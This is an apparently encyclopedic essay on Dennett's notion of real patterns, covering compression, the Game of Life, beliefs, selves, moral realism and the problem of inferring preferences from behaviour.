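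An obvious way to cheat is to name a frame "F" and send only that letter. Dennett answered that the name has to belong to a general system, and a system with a name for every possible frame needs names up to 900 bits long. His criterion is also hard to meet by luck. There are fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 890 bits, so any one system can shorten fewer than one in a thousand of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames by more than ten bits.

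The choice of system still matters. Grünwald explains that the shortest programs for the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, however long the data are. That difference hardly matters over millions of dots, but for a single frame like E it could decide whether bar code counts as real. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes a similar difficulty for large models such as neural networks, where the length of the first part depends on how precisely one writes down the model's numbers. People produce so much behavior that a fixed difference probably wouldn't matter for folk psychology. But nobody has written folk psychology as a code and measured its length, so the claim that it passes the test rests on its success in prediction.

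The phrase "whether or not anyone can concoct it" means that a pattern can exist without anyone noticing it. Dennett imagined rewriting the bits of frame B, four at a time, as hexadecimal digits (0–9 and A–F). The stripes are ten dots wide, which doesn't divide evenly into groups of four, so the digits would look random to almost anyone. Whether someone notices a pattern also depends on what they know. Chess experts can recall a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random.

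No one can be sure of having found every pattern, because no computer program can always find the shortest description of arbitrary data. Dennett's noise, for example, came from a random-number generator, and he pointed out in a footnote that a short description of the generator is enough to reproduce its output forever. A long enough stretch of the noise in frame F therefore has a real pattern by his criterion, though it isn't bar code and nobody could see it. This fits poorly with his remark that a pattern is "by definition" a candidate for recognition, unless the recognizer can have abilities that no person has.

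### Conway's Game of Life

Dots on a page don't do anything, whereas people ascribe beliefs mainly to predict what someone will do. Dennett therefore turned to the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Horton Conway devised in 1970. Despite the name, nobody plays against anybody. It runs on a grid of square cells, each of them on or off, and each cell has eight neighbors, counting the diagonals. At every tick of a clock, one rule fixes what each cell does next:

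- If exactly two of its neighbors are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick.
- Otherwise it is off.

Three cells in a horizontal row are on, and all the cells around them are off. The middle cell has two neighbors on, so it stays on. The end cells have one each, so they go off. The cells just above and below the middle one have three each, so they come on. The row becomes a column, and at the next tick it turns back into a row.

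This rule is the whole physics of the Life world. Anyone who applies it to every cell can predict the grid's future perfectly, because the rule has no exceptions and nothing about the grid is hidden.

Some arrangements appear to travel. A glider is a group of five cells that changes shape at each tick and returns to its original shape after four, one cell down and one cell to the right of where it started. Strictly speaking, nothing moves, since the cells stay in place and only switch on and off. But anyone who has learned to recognize a glider can predict that in 400 ticks it will be 100 cells down and 100 cells to the right, without applying the rule to any cell.

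Another arrangement, called an eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks. A bridge of cells forms between the two, then dies of overcrowding, destroying part of each. The eater repairs itself, but the glider usually can't. Someone describing this will naturally say that there is now one glider fewer, although at the level of cells there are no gliders to count. Descriptions in terms of gliders and eaters are far shorter than descriptions of cells, but they are less reliable, because stray cells can break a glider. Statements about gliders therefore need a qualifier such as "usually" or "provided nothing gets in the way", which the rule for cells never needs.

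Dennett asked whether gliders really move or whether there are only patterns of cells that move. By his criterion, the patterns are real because one line about a glider's position and direction can replace a long record of cells going on and off. The criterion doesn't settle how people should use the word "move".

Streams of gliders can also carry signals, and a large enough assembly of gliders and eaters can in principle form a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation a computer can, including playing chess. Dennett cited an estimate by the writer William Poundstone that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. With cells a millimeter across, the screen would be about three kilometers wide, and anyone far enough away to see all of it would see only a hazy glow.

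Suppose this machine is playing chess against itself. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts one move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over a few hundred thousand ticks, which takes perhaps 10¹⁸ small steps. An observer who takes the design stance follows the program, working with symbols and the computer's states instead of individual cells. An observer who takes the intentional stance works out white's best move, then looks up which stream of gliders stands for that move. A decent chess player could do most of this in their head.

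The last prediction is the riskiest, because the program may play badly or debris may break the machine before it finishes. Dennett admitted in a footnote that the intentional stance can usually rule out only about nine in ten of the legal moves in a chess game. That still greatly reduces the information needed to specify the machine's move. With thirty legal moves, it takes about 4.9 bits, but only 1.6 if the observer has narrowed them down to three.

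"Real Patterns" comes closest to a proof with its example of chess in the Game of Life. Nothing exists on the grid except cells obeying one rule, yet those cells form a pattern that hardly anyone would find without thinking about chess. The chess description is short, but it recovers only the moves, which are a much smaller set of data than the states of ten trillion cells. It also needs a key specifying which gliders stand for which moves. This key counts as the first part of the two-part length, and a key contrived to find a chess game in random flickering would have to be about as long as a record of the game.

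### What might produce the pattern in people

The step from the chess player to human beings is an analogy, because nobody has a wiring diagram that shows people to be machines for having beliefs. Dennett thought the savings were about as large in both cases. He also thought the philosophers he wanted to compare all accepted that folk psychology predicts well. Even Churchland had called it "a marvelous intellectual achievement" in 1979. They disagreed about why it succeeds and what its success implies about the reality of beliefs.

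Dennett ranked five positions on belief from most to least realist. Fodor, the "industrial-strength" realist, held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behavior also exists in structures inside the brain. The American philosopher Donald Davidson, a regular-strength realist, tied beliefs to the pattern in behavior. Dennett placed his own "mild realism" third. Richard Rorty, another American philosopher, was fourth, and on Dennett's reading he located the pattern only in the eye of the beholder. Churchland, who denied that there are beliefs, was last.

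The six frames fit Fodor's view. A program made them by drawing perfect stripes and then adding noise. Fodor expected people to work the same way, with an orderly process in the brain that various accidents partly obscure. So Dennett made another set of frames in nearly the opposite way. He scattered black dots so that they clustered around five positions along the row and thinned out gradually on either side. Then he repeatedly placed a window three dots high at random on the picture and changed the dots inside it to whichever color was in the majority. This produced fairly sharp edges, though no step had specified any. A careful observer could still tell the two kinds of frame apart, because the edges in the second kind are often a dot or so out of place. But someone who only wanted a short description could reasonably call both of them bar code.

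Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, argues that Dennett's analogy works only on this second model. A disturbance on a telephone line spoils a signal that was clean when it was sent, whereas the hiss on a sound recording is there from the start, and no clean version ever existed. If bar code came first, asking whether it is really in the frame would make little sense. In Brons's example, Hanako believes that John drives a Toyota. Her idea of John consists of many other beliefs about him, such as that he is tall and has a cat, and different ones are prominent on different occasions. The sentence "John drives a Toyota" simplifies all this, and there need not be a purer belief underneath.

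Dennett also suggested that such order could arise without inner sentences, because natural selection and learning keep whatever works. Birds' wings conform to aerodynamic principles that are written down nowhere in the bird, and people might reason more or less sensibly in the same way. Words then make the result look tidier than it is, as in Churchland's comparison of a sentence to a shadow. These points don't show that Fodor was wrong about the brain, but they do show that sharp patterns in behavior are weak evidence for sharp structures inside. Dennett claimed only that Fodor had gone well beyond the evidence.

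Some readers of a draft thought Dennett's view left beliefs unable to cause anything. He replied in a footnote that finding a predictive pattern of this sort is the same as finding a causal power, meaning a difference in the world that makes a later difference people can test by changing things. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. It should draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passersby in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the color of the letters would affect the crowd much less than changing what they mean.

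Prediction alone would not be enough for this reply, since a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. But the restaurant owner can change the sign and watch the crowd change, which is good evidence that people's beliefs affect what they do. A critic might still think that only the neurons cause the behavior. Dennett answered that philosophers had drawn too narrow an idea of causation from a few examples in physics and chemistry. His suspicion is reasonable, but he raised it in a footnote and gave little argument for it.

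### Brown, Jones and Ella

Two observers may pick different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagined Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the bar code pattern and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has noticed some order in what Jones calls noise, and his more complicated pattern is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says that his pattern is more real than Jones's. Jones replies that his own pattern cannot be an illusion, because betting on it has not bankrupted him.

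At even odds, Jones makes about 34 cents on each dollar he bets and Brown makes 90. But Brown's calculations are slow, and if Jones can place three bets while Brown places one, Jones earns more. Listing the exceptions over 900 dots would take about 258 bits for Brown's pattern and 823 for Jones's, so Brown's total description is shorter as long as his pattern takes fewer than 565 more bits to state than Jones's. A statistician looking for the shortest total might choose Brown's. Dennett's criterion compares each description only with the bit map, so both patterns can pass.

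According to Dennett, people rarely make this trade between simplicity and accuracy deliberately. Genetic evolution has built much of it into the sense organs, and cultural evolution has built more into ordinary ways of thinking. The result is the manifest image. Scientists make the same trade when, for example, engineers use Newton's mechanics where Einstein's would be more accurate, or economists treat traders as perfectly rational.

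Betting on the next dot also requires the pattern to continue past the edge of the frame, while compressing the frame does not. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) apply Dennett's criterion to a neural network they trained to spot cancer in images of lymph nodes from one Dutch hospital. The network scored a randomly chosen cancerous image above a randomly chosen healthy one 98% of the time on new slides from that hospital, and 94% of the time on slides from another. They conclude that it had learned regularities in how the first hospital prepared its slides as well as those due to cancer. Both kinds could shorten a description of the first hospital's images. Later attempts to improve on Dennett's criterion often add a requirement about new data.

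Brown's pattern includes Jones's and refines it, so the two men don't disagree very deeply. They disagree more deeply about a woman named Ella. That disagreement draws on a thesis of the American philosopher W. V. Quine about translating an unknown language from its speakers' behavior. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that two translators might agree on every sentence tied directly to observation and still attribute different theories to the speaker. Quine held that no fact would make one of them right. Davidson extended the problem to beliefs, because an interpreter has to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time. Someone who hears "Es regnet" during a rain shower will take it to mean that it is raining, but only by assuming that the speaker believes it is.

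Davidson did not find this alarming. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought this was a poor comparison, because switching scales never changes a prediction. Brown and Jones broadly agree about Ella's beliefs and desires, but they simplify them differently and sometimes make different bets about what will happen.

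Suppose they each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about her. Both are right 850 times and both are wrong 50 times. They disagree on the remaining 100, and each is right about half of those. Both men are right 90% of the time, and each has found a real pattern. If there is also no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can use those errors to improve. Someone who knew both readings could bet more confidently where they agreed, but would do no better than chance where they didn't.

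One of those 100 occasions may be momentous. In Dennett's example, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, Jones disagrees, and she does it. Dennett argued that this need not show that Brown understood her and Jones did not. Jones can attribute his failure to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. The evidence would no doubt have favored Brown in the last few seconds, and a detailed enough study of her brain might have given earlier warning. But that study would have meant giving up the intentional stance, and both men had agreed to treat such details as noise.

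An interpreter can excuse only so much. If Jones insisted that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, he would soon need another fantasy to explain that one. Each addition would lengthen his description and so count against it in the two-part length. Dennett concluded that two compact and reliable interpretations could still disagree about a crucial case, with no deeper fact to show which of them gives her real beliefs. The observer would then choose on practical grounds, such as how dangerous an error would be. Anyone responsible for Ella's safety would have a good reason to prefer Brown's interpretation.

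This conclusion depends on Fodor being wrong, because if Ella's intention were a sentence stored in her brain, finding that sentence would settle what she intended. Dennett also granted that in many cases one interpretation would eventually prove better, and he gave no actual example of two that had remained equally good. He made a good case that this could happen, but didn't show that it is common. Even the possibility is a problem for a realist, because both patterns would be real and yet there might be no answer to whether Ella had meant to die.

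### Astrology, neuroscience and mild realism

Rorty could say that folk psychology only appears to succeed because the people who use it keep encouraging one another. Dennett replied with the example of astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate set of patterns. He wrote that people have made money by selling astrological predictions, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on them. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart is accurate about the coast. Dennett thought folk psychology passes the same kind of test.

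The reply is convincing for bets that anyone can settle by looking, such as whether a car will arrive with two people in it. It is less convincing for a prediction that someone will feel hurt, because whoever judges the result has to use folk psychology again. But there are more than enough bets of the first kind to distinguish folk psychology from astrology.

In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) declined Rorty's invitation to draw more radical conclusions. He said he was shy of ultimate conclusions about "Reality" and other grand topics, and preferred to work out surprising implications of ordinary science. He had also ended *Real Patterns* by declining to say whether his view was a sort of realism or instrumentalism, because he found the view clearer than either label. Brons notes that other philosophers more often call it instrumentalism.

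A pattern can be real even if the things people use to describe it are not. Ancient astronomers predicted the positions of the planets with epicycles, small circles whose centers moved around larger ones. Their tables captured a real pattern, but no planet moved on an epicycle. A critic could say the same of beliefs. Dennett has to reply that epicycles were supposed to be the planets' actual paths, whereas ascribing a belief only describes how someone is disposed to behave. He did hold this view of belief, comparing belief reports to indirect measurements of a person's dispositions. But a reader who thinks that beliefs are states inside the head will accept the pattern and still want to know whether those states exist.

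Churchland objected that neuroscientists would find a much better pattern. Dennett agreed that a description of the brain must eventually predict some of what counts as noise in folk psychology. If it went down to individual neurons, it would be the bit map. But he expected such a description to be so hard to use that people would keep the old one, just as they still talk about tables and chairs even though physics describes them more accurately. He said that a general system more valuable than the intentional stance was possible, but that he would happily bet against it.

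The bet is more about what people will find worth using than about whether beliefs exist, so practical tradeoffs are the right consideration there. By Dennett's criterion, folk psychology picks out a real pattern if it describes the data more efficiently than the bit map does. A better neuroscience would not make that pattern unreal, just as Brown's discovery did not make Jones's pattern unreal.

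## 1992–2025: from beliefs to selves and values

### Centers of narrative gravity

Common sense holds that each person's beliefs and desires belong to a self. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) compared that self to a chair's center of gravity. The essay grew out of remarks he made in 1983, so its main idea is older than "Real Patterns" and doesn't involve counting bits.

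If someone sticks bubble gum to the handle of a water pitcher, the pitcher's center of gravity can jump without passing through the points in between. Yet "its center of gravity is low" can explain why a lamp doesn't tip over, just as "it's nailed to the table" can. Dennett also imagined a steam-powered unicycle whose center of gravity happened to follow exactly the same path as one iron atom in the crankshaft. He said it would still be a mistake to think the center of gravity was that atom, and he thought that looking for the self in a particular brain cell was the same kind of mistake.

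Dennett used a story about a robot to explain where the pattern we call a self is found. A computer that understands nothing writes novels, one of which begins "Call me Gilbert". The computer has wheels and a camera, and Gilbert's adventures start to match what happens to the machine. If someone hits it with a baseball bat, Gilbert is soon hit in the story by a person who looks like the attacker. If it gets locked in a closet, it calls for help, and then sends whoever lets it out a thank-you note from Gilbert. No component of the machine is Gilbert, but a reader who keeps track of Gilbert can predict what the machine will write next without knowing anything about its program.

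On this view, a self is a pattern in what a body does and says over many years, including what it says about itself. Because of this pattern, other people can use what someone said last month to predict what she will do today. If a doctor thinks of herself as someone who never turns a patient away, her friends can predict that she will answer the phone during dinner and feel ashamed if she lets it ring.

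Selves also have gaps, as fictional characters do. The question of whether Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his left shoulder blade has no answer, because nothing in the stories settles it. John Updike could have filled a gap in the youth of his character Rabbit Angstrom by writing another novel, and Dennett thought people do something similar when they reinterpret their own pasts. He allowed that one body could have two selves, if its behavior made much better sense as the story of two characters.

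### Whether this denies that selves exist

Dennett called the self "a theorist's fiction" and ended the essay with David Hume's report of looking inside himself and finding only particular perceptions. An obvious objection is that Dennett was politely denying that selves exist. The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker criticized him for making the self a fiction. In *Artifactual selves*, Dennett (2016) replied that a theorist's fiction is an abstraction, not an illusion. He compared the self to the Equator, and to dollars, poems and software, which are not made of any material but depend on material things to carry them.

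This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that talking about selves is like talking about ghosts. A sailor who records crossing the Equator has made no mistake, although there is no line on the water. But many people believe that a self is a single commander inside the head, and Dennett thought there are no selves of that kind. He drew on Michael Gazzaniga's research with patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. In one experiment, a patient feels an object in a bag with the left hand and has to name it. Touch signals from that hand go to the right hemisphere, while the left usually controls speech. When the object was a pencil, some patients got around this by pressing its point into the palm. Pain signals reach both hemispheres, so the left could then start guessing. Dennett, following Gazzaniga, concluded that an ordinary mind is also a bundle of partly independent systems,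 and that people exaggerate its unity when they tell their own stories.

A harder problem for Dennett is that people's stories about themselves can be wrong. A man may sincerely describe himself as generous and never give anybody anything. His story predicts what he will say about himself and his past conduct predicts what he will do, so there are two patterns, and it is unclear which of them is his self. A chair doesn't have this problem, because its center of gravity depends only on where its mass is. Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, argues that Dennett realized only part of the potential of his analogy, and proposes that the self is a center of psychological rather than narrative gravity. A view of this kind could count the man's stinginess as part of his self, even though his story leaves it out.

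### How people might learn the categories of common sense

Dennett mostly took common-sense categories for granted and asked whether the things they name are real. Gładziejewski asks how people acquire those categories, and answers that the brain extracts compressible patterns from sensory signals.

His argument rests on a link between short descriptions and probable ones. In an ideal code, the two-part description length of some data *D* under a model *M* is

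log₂(1/*P*(*M*)) + log₂(1/*P*(*D*|*M*)),

where *P*(*M*) is the probability of the model before anyone sees the data, and *P*(*D*|*M*) is the probability of the data if the model is true. By Bayes' rule, a model's probability after the data come in is proportional to *P*(*M*) × *P*(*D*|*M*). The model with the shortest total is therefore also the most probable one.

Suppose someone hears scratching at the door. Before the noise, they thought a cat was outside with probability 1/8 and a strong wind was blowing with probability 1/2. A cat would make that noise with probability 1/4 and the wind with probability 1/128. Describing the cat and the noise takes 3 + 2 = 5 bits, while describing the wind and the noise takes 1 + 7 = 8. The cat description is three bits shorter, so the cat is 2³ = 8 times as probable as the wind.

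A brain couldn't do this calculation exactly for everything it perceives. According to a theory called predictive processing, the brain approximates the answer by constantly predicting its sensory input and adjusting its model when the predictions fail. Gładziejewski argues that a brain working this way will come to represent cats. The movement of a cat's paws is a good guide to where its tail is going, so treating paws and tail as parts of one object makes the description much shorter, while grouping the cat's whiskers with a pizza crust and the dust on a cupboard hardly shortens it.

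He explains selves in the same way. Some regularities in a person's sensory input come from the person. When someone types, the feeling in their fingertips results from their own movements, and their hunger in the morning results from their habit of skipping breakfast. A brain can predict these signals more efficiently if it attributes them to one lasting cause, "me". Regularities over very short times give the sense of being a body in a particular place (the minimal self). Regularities over years give the sense of being someone with a history, a character and a job (the narrative self). Unlike a belief about a center of gravity, a belief about oneself can also become true because one holds it, for example when someone who thinks of themselves as an early riser sets an alarm and so gets up early.

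Gładziejewski uses the Game of Life to ask whether such a self is real enough. If someone pauses the game, swaps two cells of one glider with two cells of another and restarts it, both gliders carry on as before. No fact about the grid determines which glider is now which. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued similarly that personal identity involves no deeper fact beyond the continuities in a person's body and mind. Gładziejewski concludes that philosophers who deny the self and those who defend it may agree about the facts. The deniers think a self would have to be a soul or some other lasting substance, while the defenders accept a pattern as a self.

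This seems right about much of the dispute over selves. The account of how people learn categories is less secure, because Gładziejewski assumes that predictive processing literally describes what the brain does. He also acknowledges that nobody knows whether the brain's codes are close to ideal.

Gładziejewski also places the patterns in one person's sensory input, whereas Dennett's Martian and Earthling watch the same kitchen. He accepts that a brain in a vat with the same input as an ordinary person would have the same real patterns, so its doors would be as real as anyone else's. By the same reasoning, its friends would be real patterns too, even if the computer simulated only their appearance and behavior. But people who ask whether their friends are real usually want to know more than whether there are such patterns in their sensory input.

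### Promises in the manifest image

Gładziejewski's account covers abilities that develop early and mostly without help from culture, such as seeing objects, and leaves out moral rules. Dennett's own lists of what the manifest image contains are much longer. In *Kinds of Things*, Dennett (2011) set out to describe the "riotous assembly" of things that ordinary people believe in, as tolerantly as he could and without trying to say which of them ultimately exist. In *Comment on Schliesser*, Dennett (2018) included promises and dollars alongside people, colors and songs. He asked what the chemical formula for a promise might be, to show how badly the everyday list of things matches the physicist's. In a passage from *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* that Thomas Nagel quotes in The New York Review of Books, the list also includes opportunities and mistakes. These are partly matters of value, since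 calling something a mistake requires some standard for getting it right.

Dennett explained the origin of such standards through evolution. He held that reasons existed long before anyone could think about them. For example, spots that look like eyes help a butterfly by scaring off birds, so the spots have a reason even though the butterfly doesn't know it. People can state reasons, ask one another for them and change their behavior in response, and a section of *Freedom Evolves* is titled "How We Captured Reasons and Made Them Our Own". The book's account of moral emotions applies well to promises. A temptation gets much stronger as it gets closer, and guilt or shame can help someone resist it and so earn others' trust. Dennett told Publishers Weekly (2003) in an interview about the book that growing from an infant into a moral agent must have a natural explanation, and that understanding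 it would help people protect their freedom, which could go extinct.

Suppose Tom promises to drive a friend to the airport at five in the morning. Anyone who knows this can predict that he will set an alarm, that his car will be outside the friend's house at five, and that he will apologize if it isn't. The predictions are the same whether he promised aloud, by text message or with a nod, although those acts have little in common physically. We can also infer that he would have stayed in bed without the promise. By Dennett's criterion, promising is a real pattern, and so is the value Tom and his friends place on keeping promises.

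It doesn't follow that promise-keeping is worth valuing. Suppose that on the way Tom finds an injured cyclist, and can either stop to help or get his friend to the airport. Two observers might agree about everything he will do and everything people will say about it afterwards, and still disagree about whether he ought to stop. Unlike Brown and Jones, who made different bets when they disagreed about Ella, Tom's observers have nothing to bet on.

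Cruelty can be as predictable as kindness. If a boy torments whichever child is new to the school each September, we can predict a great deal from the short description "he enjoys humiliating people", including what he will do when the teacher leaves the room. Members of a gang may value revenge as reliably as Tom values keeping his word. If we can predict what they do by assuming they value revenge, we are justified in saying that they value it, but that gives nobody a reason to join them.

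Prediction can help people decide what to value when they want one thing for the sake of another. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the example of the chess program AlphaZero, which learned to value its queen because keeping the queen usually helps it win. If keeping the queen turned out not to help, further games would correct that value. Similarly, someone who values promises because they help people cooperate can check whether they do. But AlphaZero had no further goal it could use to correct how it valued winning. Petersen therefore separates the question of which values a system has from that of which values it would be good for it to have.

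### Goodness as a higher-level property

Naturalist moral realists deny that such a gap exists. They think goodness is a natural property, like temperature, and that people can discover it because it explains things. The American philosopher Peter Railton gave an example in "Moral Realism" (1986). Lonnie, who is traveling abroad, feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, so milk would make him worse, while clear liquids would help. Railton held that what is good for Lonnie is what a fully informed version of him would want him to want. Lonnie happens to drink 7-Up, feels better the next day, and is inclined to look for it the next time he is ill on a trip. The fact that 7-Up was good for him helps explain why his desires changed, even though he never understood what was wrong.

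Railton based his account of moral rightness on what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. He suggested that when a society badly neglects some group's interests, this tends to produce discontent, which can push the society to change. In "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), Richard Boyd compared goodness to health. Things like friendship, physical well-being and control over one's own life tend to support one another, so they occur together. Boyd held that this cluster and whatever holds it together define goodness.

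This is a strong reply to the example of the bully. Railton and Boyd claim that goodness is one particular pattern, not that whatever is predictable is good, so cruelty can be real and still tend to destroy goodness. "Good for Lonnie" also does well by Dennett's standard, because it covers water, weak tea and 7-Up in one short phrase and predicts what he will learn to want.

The moral version is harder to confirm. Slaveholding societies lasted for centuries, and whether an oppressed group revolts depends on its power as well as its interests. But Railton claimed only a tendency, and a weak pattern can still be real.

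Even if the pattern exists, someone can ask why anyone should be guided by it. Lonnie has an answer, because he wants to feel better. A slaveholder could agree that abolition would be best if everyone's interests counted equally, and then ask why he should count them equally. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a related objection with an imaginary planet where people use "good" much as we do, but where the word tracks a different natural property. If "good" worked like "water", the two populations would be talking about different things, but to most readers they seem to disagree about what is good. Realists can reply that this intuition is mistaken, but they then have to explain what moral disagreement is about.

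Neither Railton nor Boyd claimed that everyone who recognizes goodness will pursue it. Railton explicitly allowed that a rational person might lack a reason to do what morality requires. So on their theory, goodness might be a real pattern that another kind of mind could discover without acting on it. Whether AI systems act on human values is an empirical question.

### Splitting behavior into goals and mistakes

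Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that favoring simple explanations does not guarantee that an observer can work out what people value. The examples so far have assumed that the observer can. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program is meant to infer a person's goals from their behavior. Behavior depends both on a person's goals and on how well they pursue them, so the program has to infer both at once. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part a planner, meaning a rule that turns goals into actions and includes all the person's biases and lapses.

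Suppose Mara sometimes orders lunch the night before and sometimes chooses at the counter. She always orders salad in advance and always takes cake at the counter. Each of these splits fits her behavior perfectly:

| Her goal | Her way of choosing | What would serve the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy food | Picks what she wants, but gives in to cake within reach | Salad both times |
| Whatever she actually picks | Always picks what she wants most | Salad in advance, cake at the counter |
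| The opposite of what she actually picks | Always picks what she wants least | Cake in advance, salad at the counter |
| None | Follows a fixed list of responses | Anything |
| Unhealthy food | Reverses her goal, then picks as in the first row | Cake both times |

Most people would choose the first row. It is natural to hope that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, would choose it too. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by *K*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Any split that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, because a short program can apply the planner to the goals and read off the actions. So no split can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior itself. But the three splits in the middle of the table are just that description plus a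 few standard instructions, such as "pick the action with the highest score". It follows that

*K*(any of these three) ≤ *K*(any split that fits) + *c*,

where *c* is the cost of the extra instructions. Reversing a goal and adding a second reversal to the planner costs almost nothing either, so "unhealthy food" is about as simple as "healthy food".

More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what Mara would do in every situation. The argument depends on the programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the sensible split was a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the extra instructions be short.

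The size of *c* matters more than the phrase "about as simple" suggests. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, as in the usual version of Occam's razor, a difference of 20 bits would make one split about a million times as probable as another. The theorem doesn't establish whether the sensible split has an advantage of that size. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is more complex than the others. They point out that a sensible split of a real person would have to specify the strength of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, so a split would have to include many choices that the person's behavior doesn't determine.

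In a 2019 reply, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the same reasoning would stop physicists from using simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions, which suggests that it proves too much. This is a fair challenge to the conjecture, since the shortest description of Mara's behavior might well include her actual goals. But it doesn't rule out rival descriptions that are nearly as short. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the original paper, observes that when two theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use to predict. The choice of theory does matter a great deal when someone uses it to choose Mara's lunch for her.

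The main approach has been to add assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann praised an early attempt in which a program starts with the assumption that people are roughly rational, with random errors, and then adjusts its model of how they plan to fit what they do. They doubted that evolution could supply the missing assumption, because human goals differ from what evolution selects for. They noted that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, and concluded that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity.

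Dennett's intentional stance had included such assumptions from the start, in its list of basic desires to attribute to anyone. They are reasonable and rule out most of Mara's stranger splits. But an observer who uses them relies on more than compression to infer her values from her behavior.

Evidence about Mara's brain might help, since the theorem covers only behavior. If her brain computed how healthy each dish was and another process then overrode the result, that would favor the first row of the table. Somebody would still have to decide which process represented her goal and which interfered with it, and Petersen notes that a machine's internal state usually doesn't settle what it values either.

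## 1993–2026: attempts to say which patterns are real

The rival accounts of Mara's lunches are about equally short. If one of them describes her behavior more briefly than the bit map does, the others probably do too, and by Dennett's criterion each has found a real pattern. Dennett could accept this, as he accepted Brown's and Jones's conflicting readings of Ella. But if any pattern that saves a few bits is real, there are enormously many real patterns, and people seem free to talk about whichever ones suit them. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, argued that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to capture the sense in which people take minds to be real. He also complained that Dennett systematically avoided saying how beliefs relate to anything physical.

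The American philosopher David Lewis gave the example of a trout-turkey, which consists of the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey. Anyone who keeps both animals can predict fairly well what their trout-turkey will weigh next week, so a short description covers a lot of data about it. But hardly anyone wants to say that trout-turkeys exist in addition to trout and turkeys.

### Haugeland on recognizing a pattern

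In "Pattern and Being" (1993), the American philosopher John Haugeland started from Dennett's remark that a pattern is a candidate for recognition. Recognition can go wrong, so something must determine whether it is correct. If somebody seeing a face in a cloud were the only test of whether one is there, nobody could be mistaken about it, and "recognizing" the face would be no achievement.

Chess has standards that the cloud lacks. Players usually recognize a knight by its horse's head, but a salt shaker can stand in for a lost knight, because what makes something a knight is how it moves in a game that follows the rules. If someone takes a piece for a knight and then sees it slide diagonally across the board, either they misidentified the piece, the player made an illegal move, or the game isn't chess. Haugeland called requirements of this kind constitutive standards. He thought that objects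 such as knights exist only as parts of a larger pattern that such standards govern.

For beliefs, the standard is rationality. If an interpreter attributes to Mrs. Gardner the belief that the boss is coming to dinner, and she does nothing about it, the interpreter has to explain why (perhaps her husband is cooking) or withdraw the attribution. An interpreter who would attribute the belief whatever she did hasn't recognized anything. A member of an online reading group on the essay suggested, in Streetlight's *Reading for Feburary* (2016), that instinctive behavior in animals would have a less demanding standard, such as whether it makes ecological sense.

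Haugeland's account faces a difficulty because people invented the rules of chess. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* argues that he ends up close to conventionalism about our relation to the world, and so without the robust objectivity he wanted. If interpreters insist on finding people rational, their success may be partly their own doing. But insisting on a standard doesn't ensure that anything meets it. Someone could hold clouds to the rules of chess, but the clouds wouldn't conform to them. How often people's behavior meets the standard of rationality is a fact about their behavior that Dennett's criterion can measure. Haugeland adds an account of what it would mean to get a belief wrong, which counting bits doesn't provide.

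### Rainforests and fluids

In *Rainforest Realism* (2000), Don Ross replied to Quine's taste for "desert landscapes", meaning the shortest possible list of what exists. Ross proposed that to exist is to be a real pattern, and he added two requirements to Dennett's. First, the pattern must be projectible from at least one physically possible perspective, meaning that an observer there could use it to predict unseen data better than chance. Second, the data must have some feature that an observer with that perspective could not track without the pattern.

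A perspective in this sense is a position that some observer could occupy, with the information available there, whether or not anybody does. So a pattern that only a bat could detect may be real. The requirement also gives an answer to Nozick's Martians. Someone listening in Mrs. Gardner's kitchen has no access to the particles in her husband's office, and can predict his arrival only from what he intends to do. Since an observer could be in that kitchen, beliefs and intentions meet the requirement, even if a Martian somewhere else could predict his arrival without them. One drawback is that the requirement might also count some very odd patterns as real, because a very poorly placed observer might need them.

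David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, used Dennett's idea in 2003 to argue that the parallel worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics really exist. He formulated "Dennett's criterion", under which a pattern is real if the theories that include it are useful, above all for explaining and predicting. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (2024), he explains the criterion with a sealed box of fluid a few centimeters across. One description gives the positions and velocities of about 10²⁴ atoms, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ numbers. Another describes a continuous fluid whose density, pressure and temperature vary smoothly and obey the Navier–Stokes equations.

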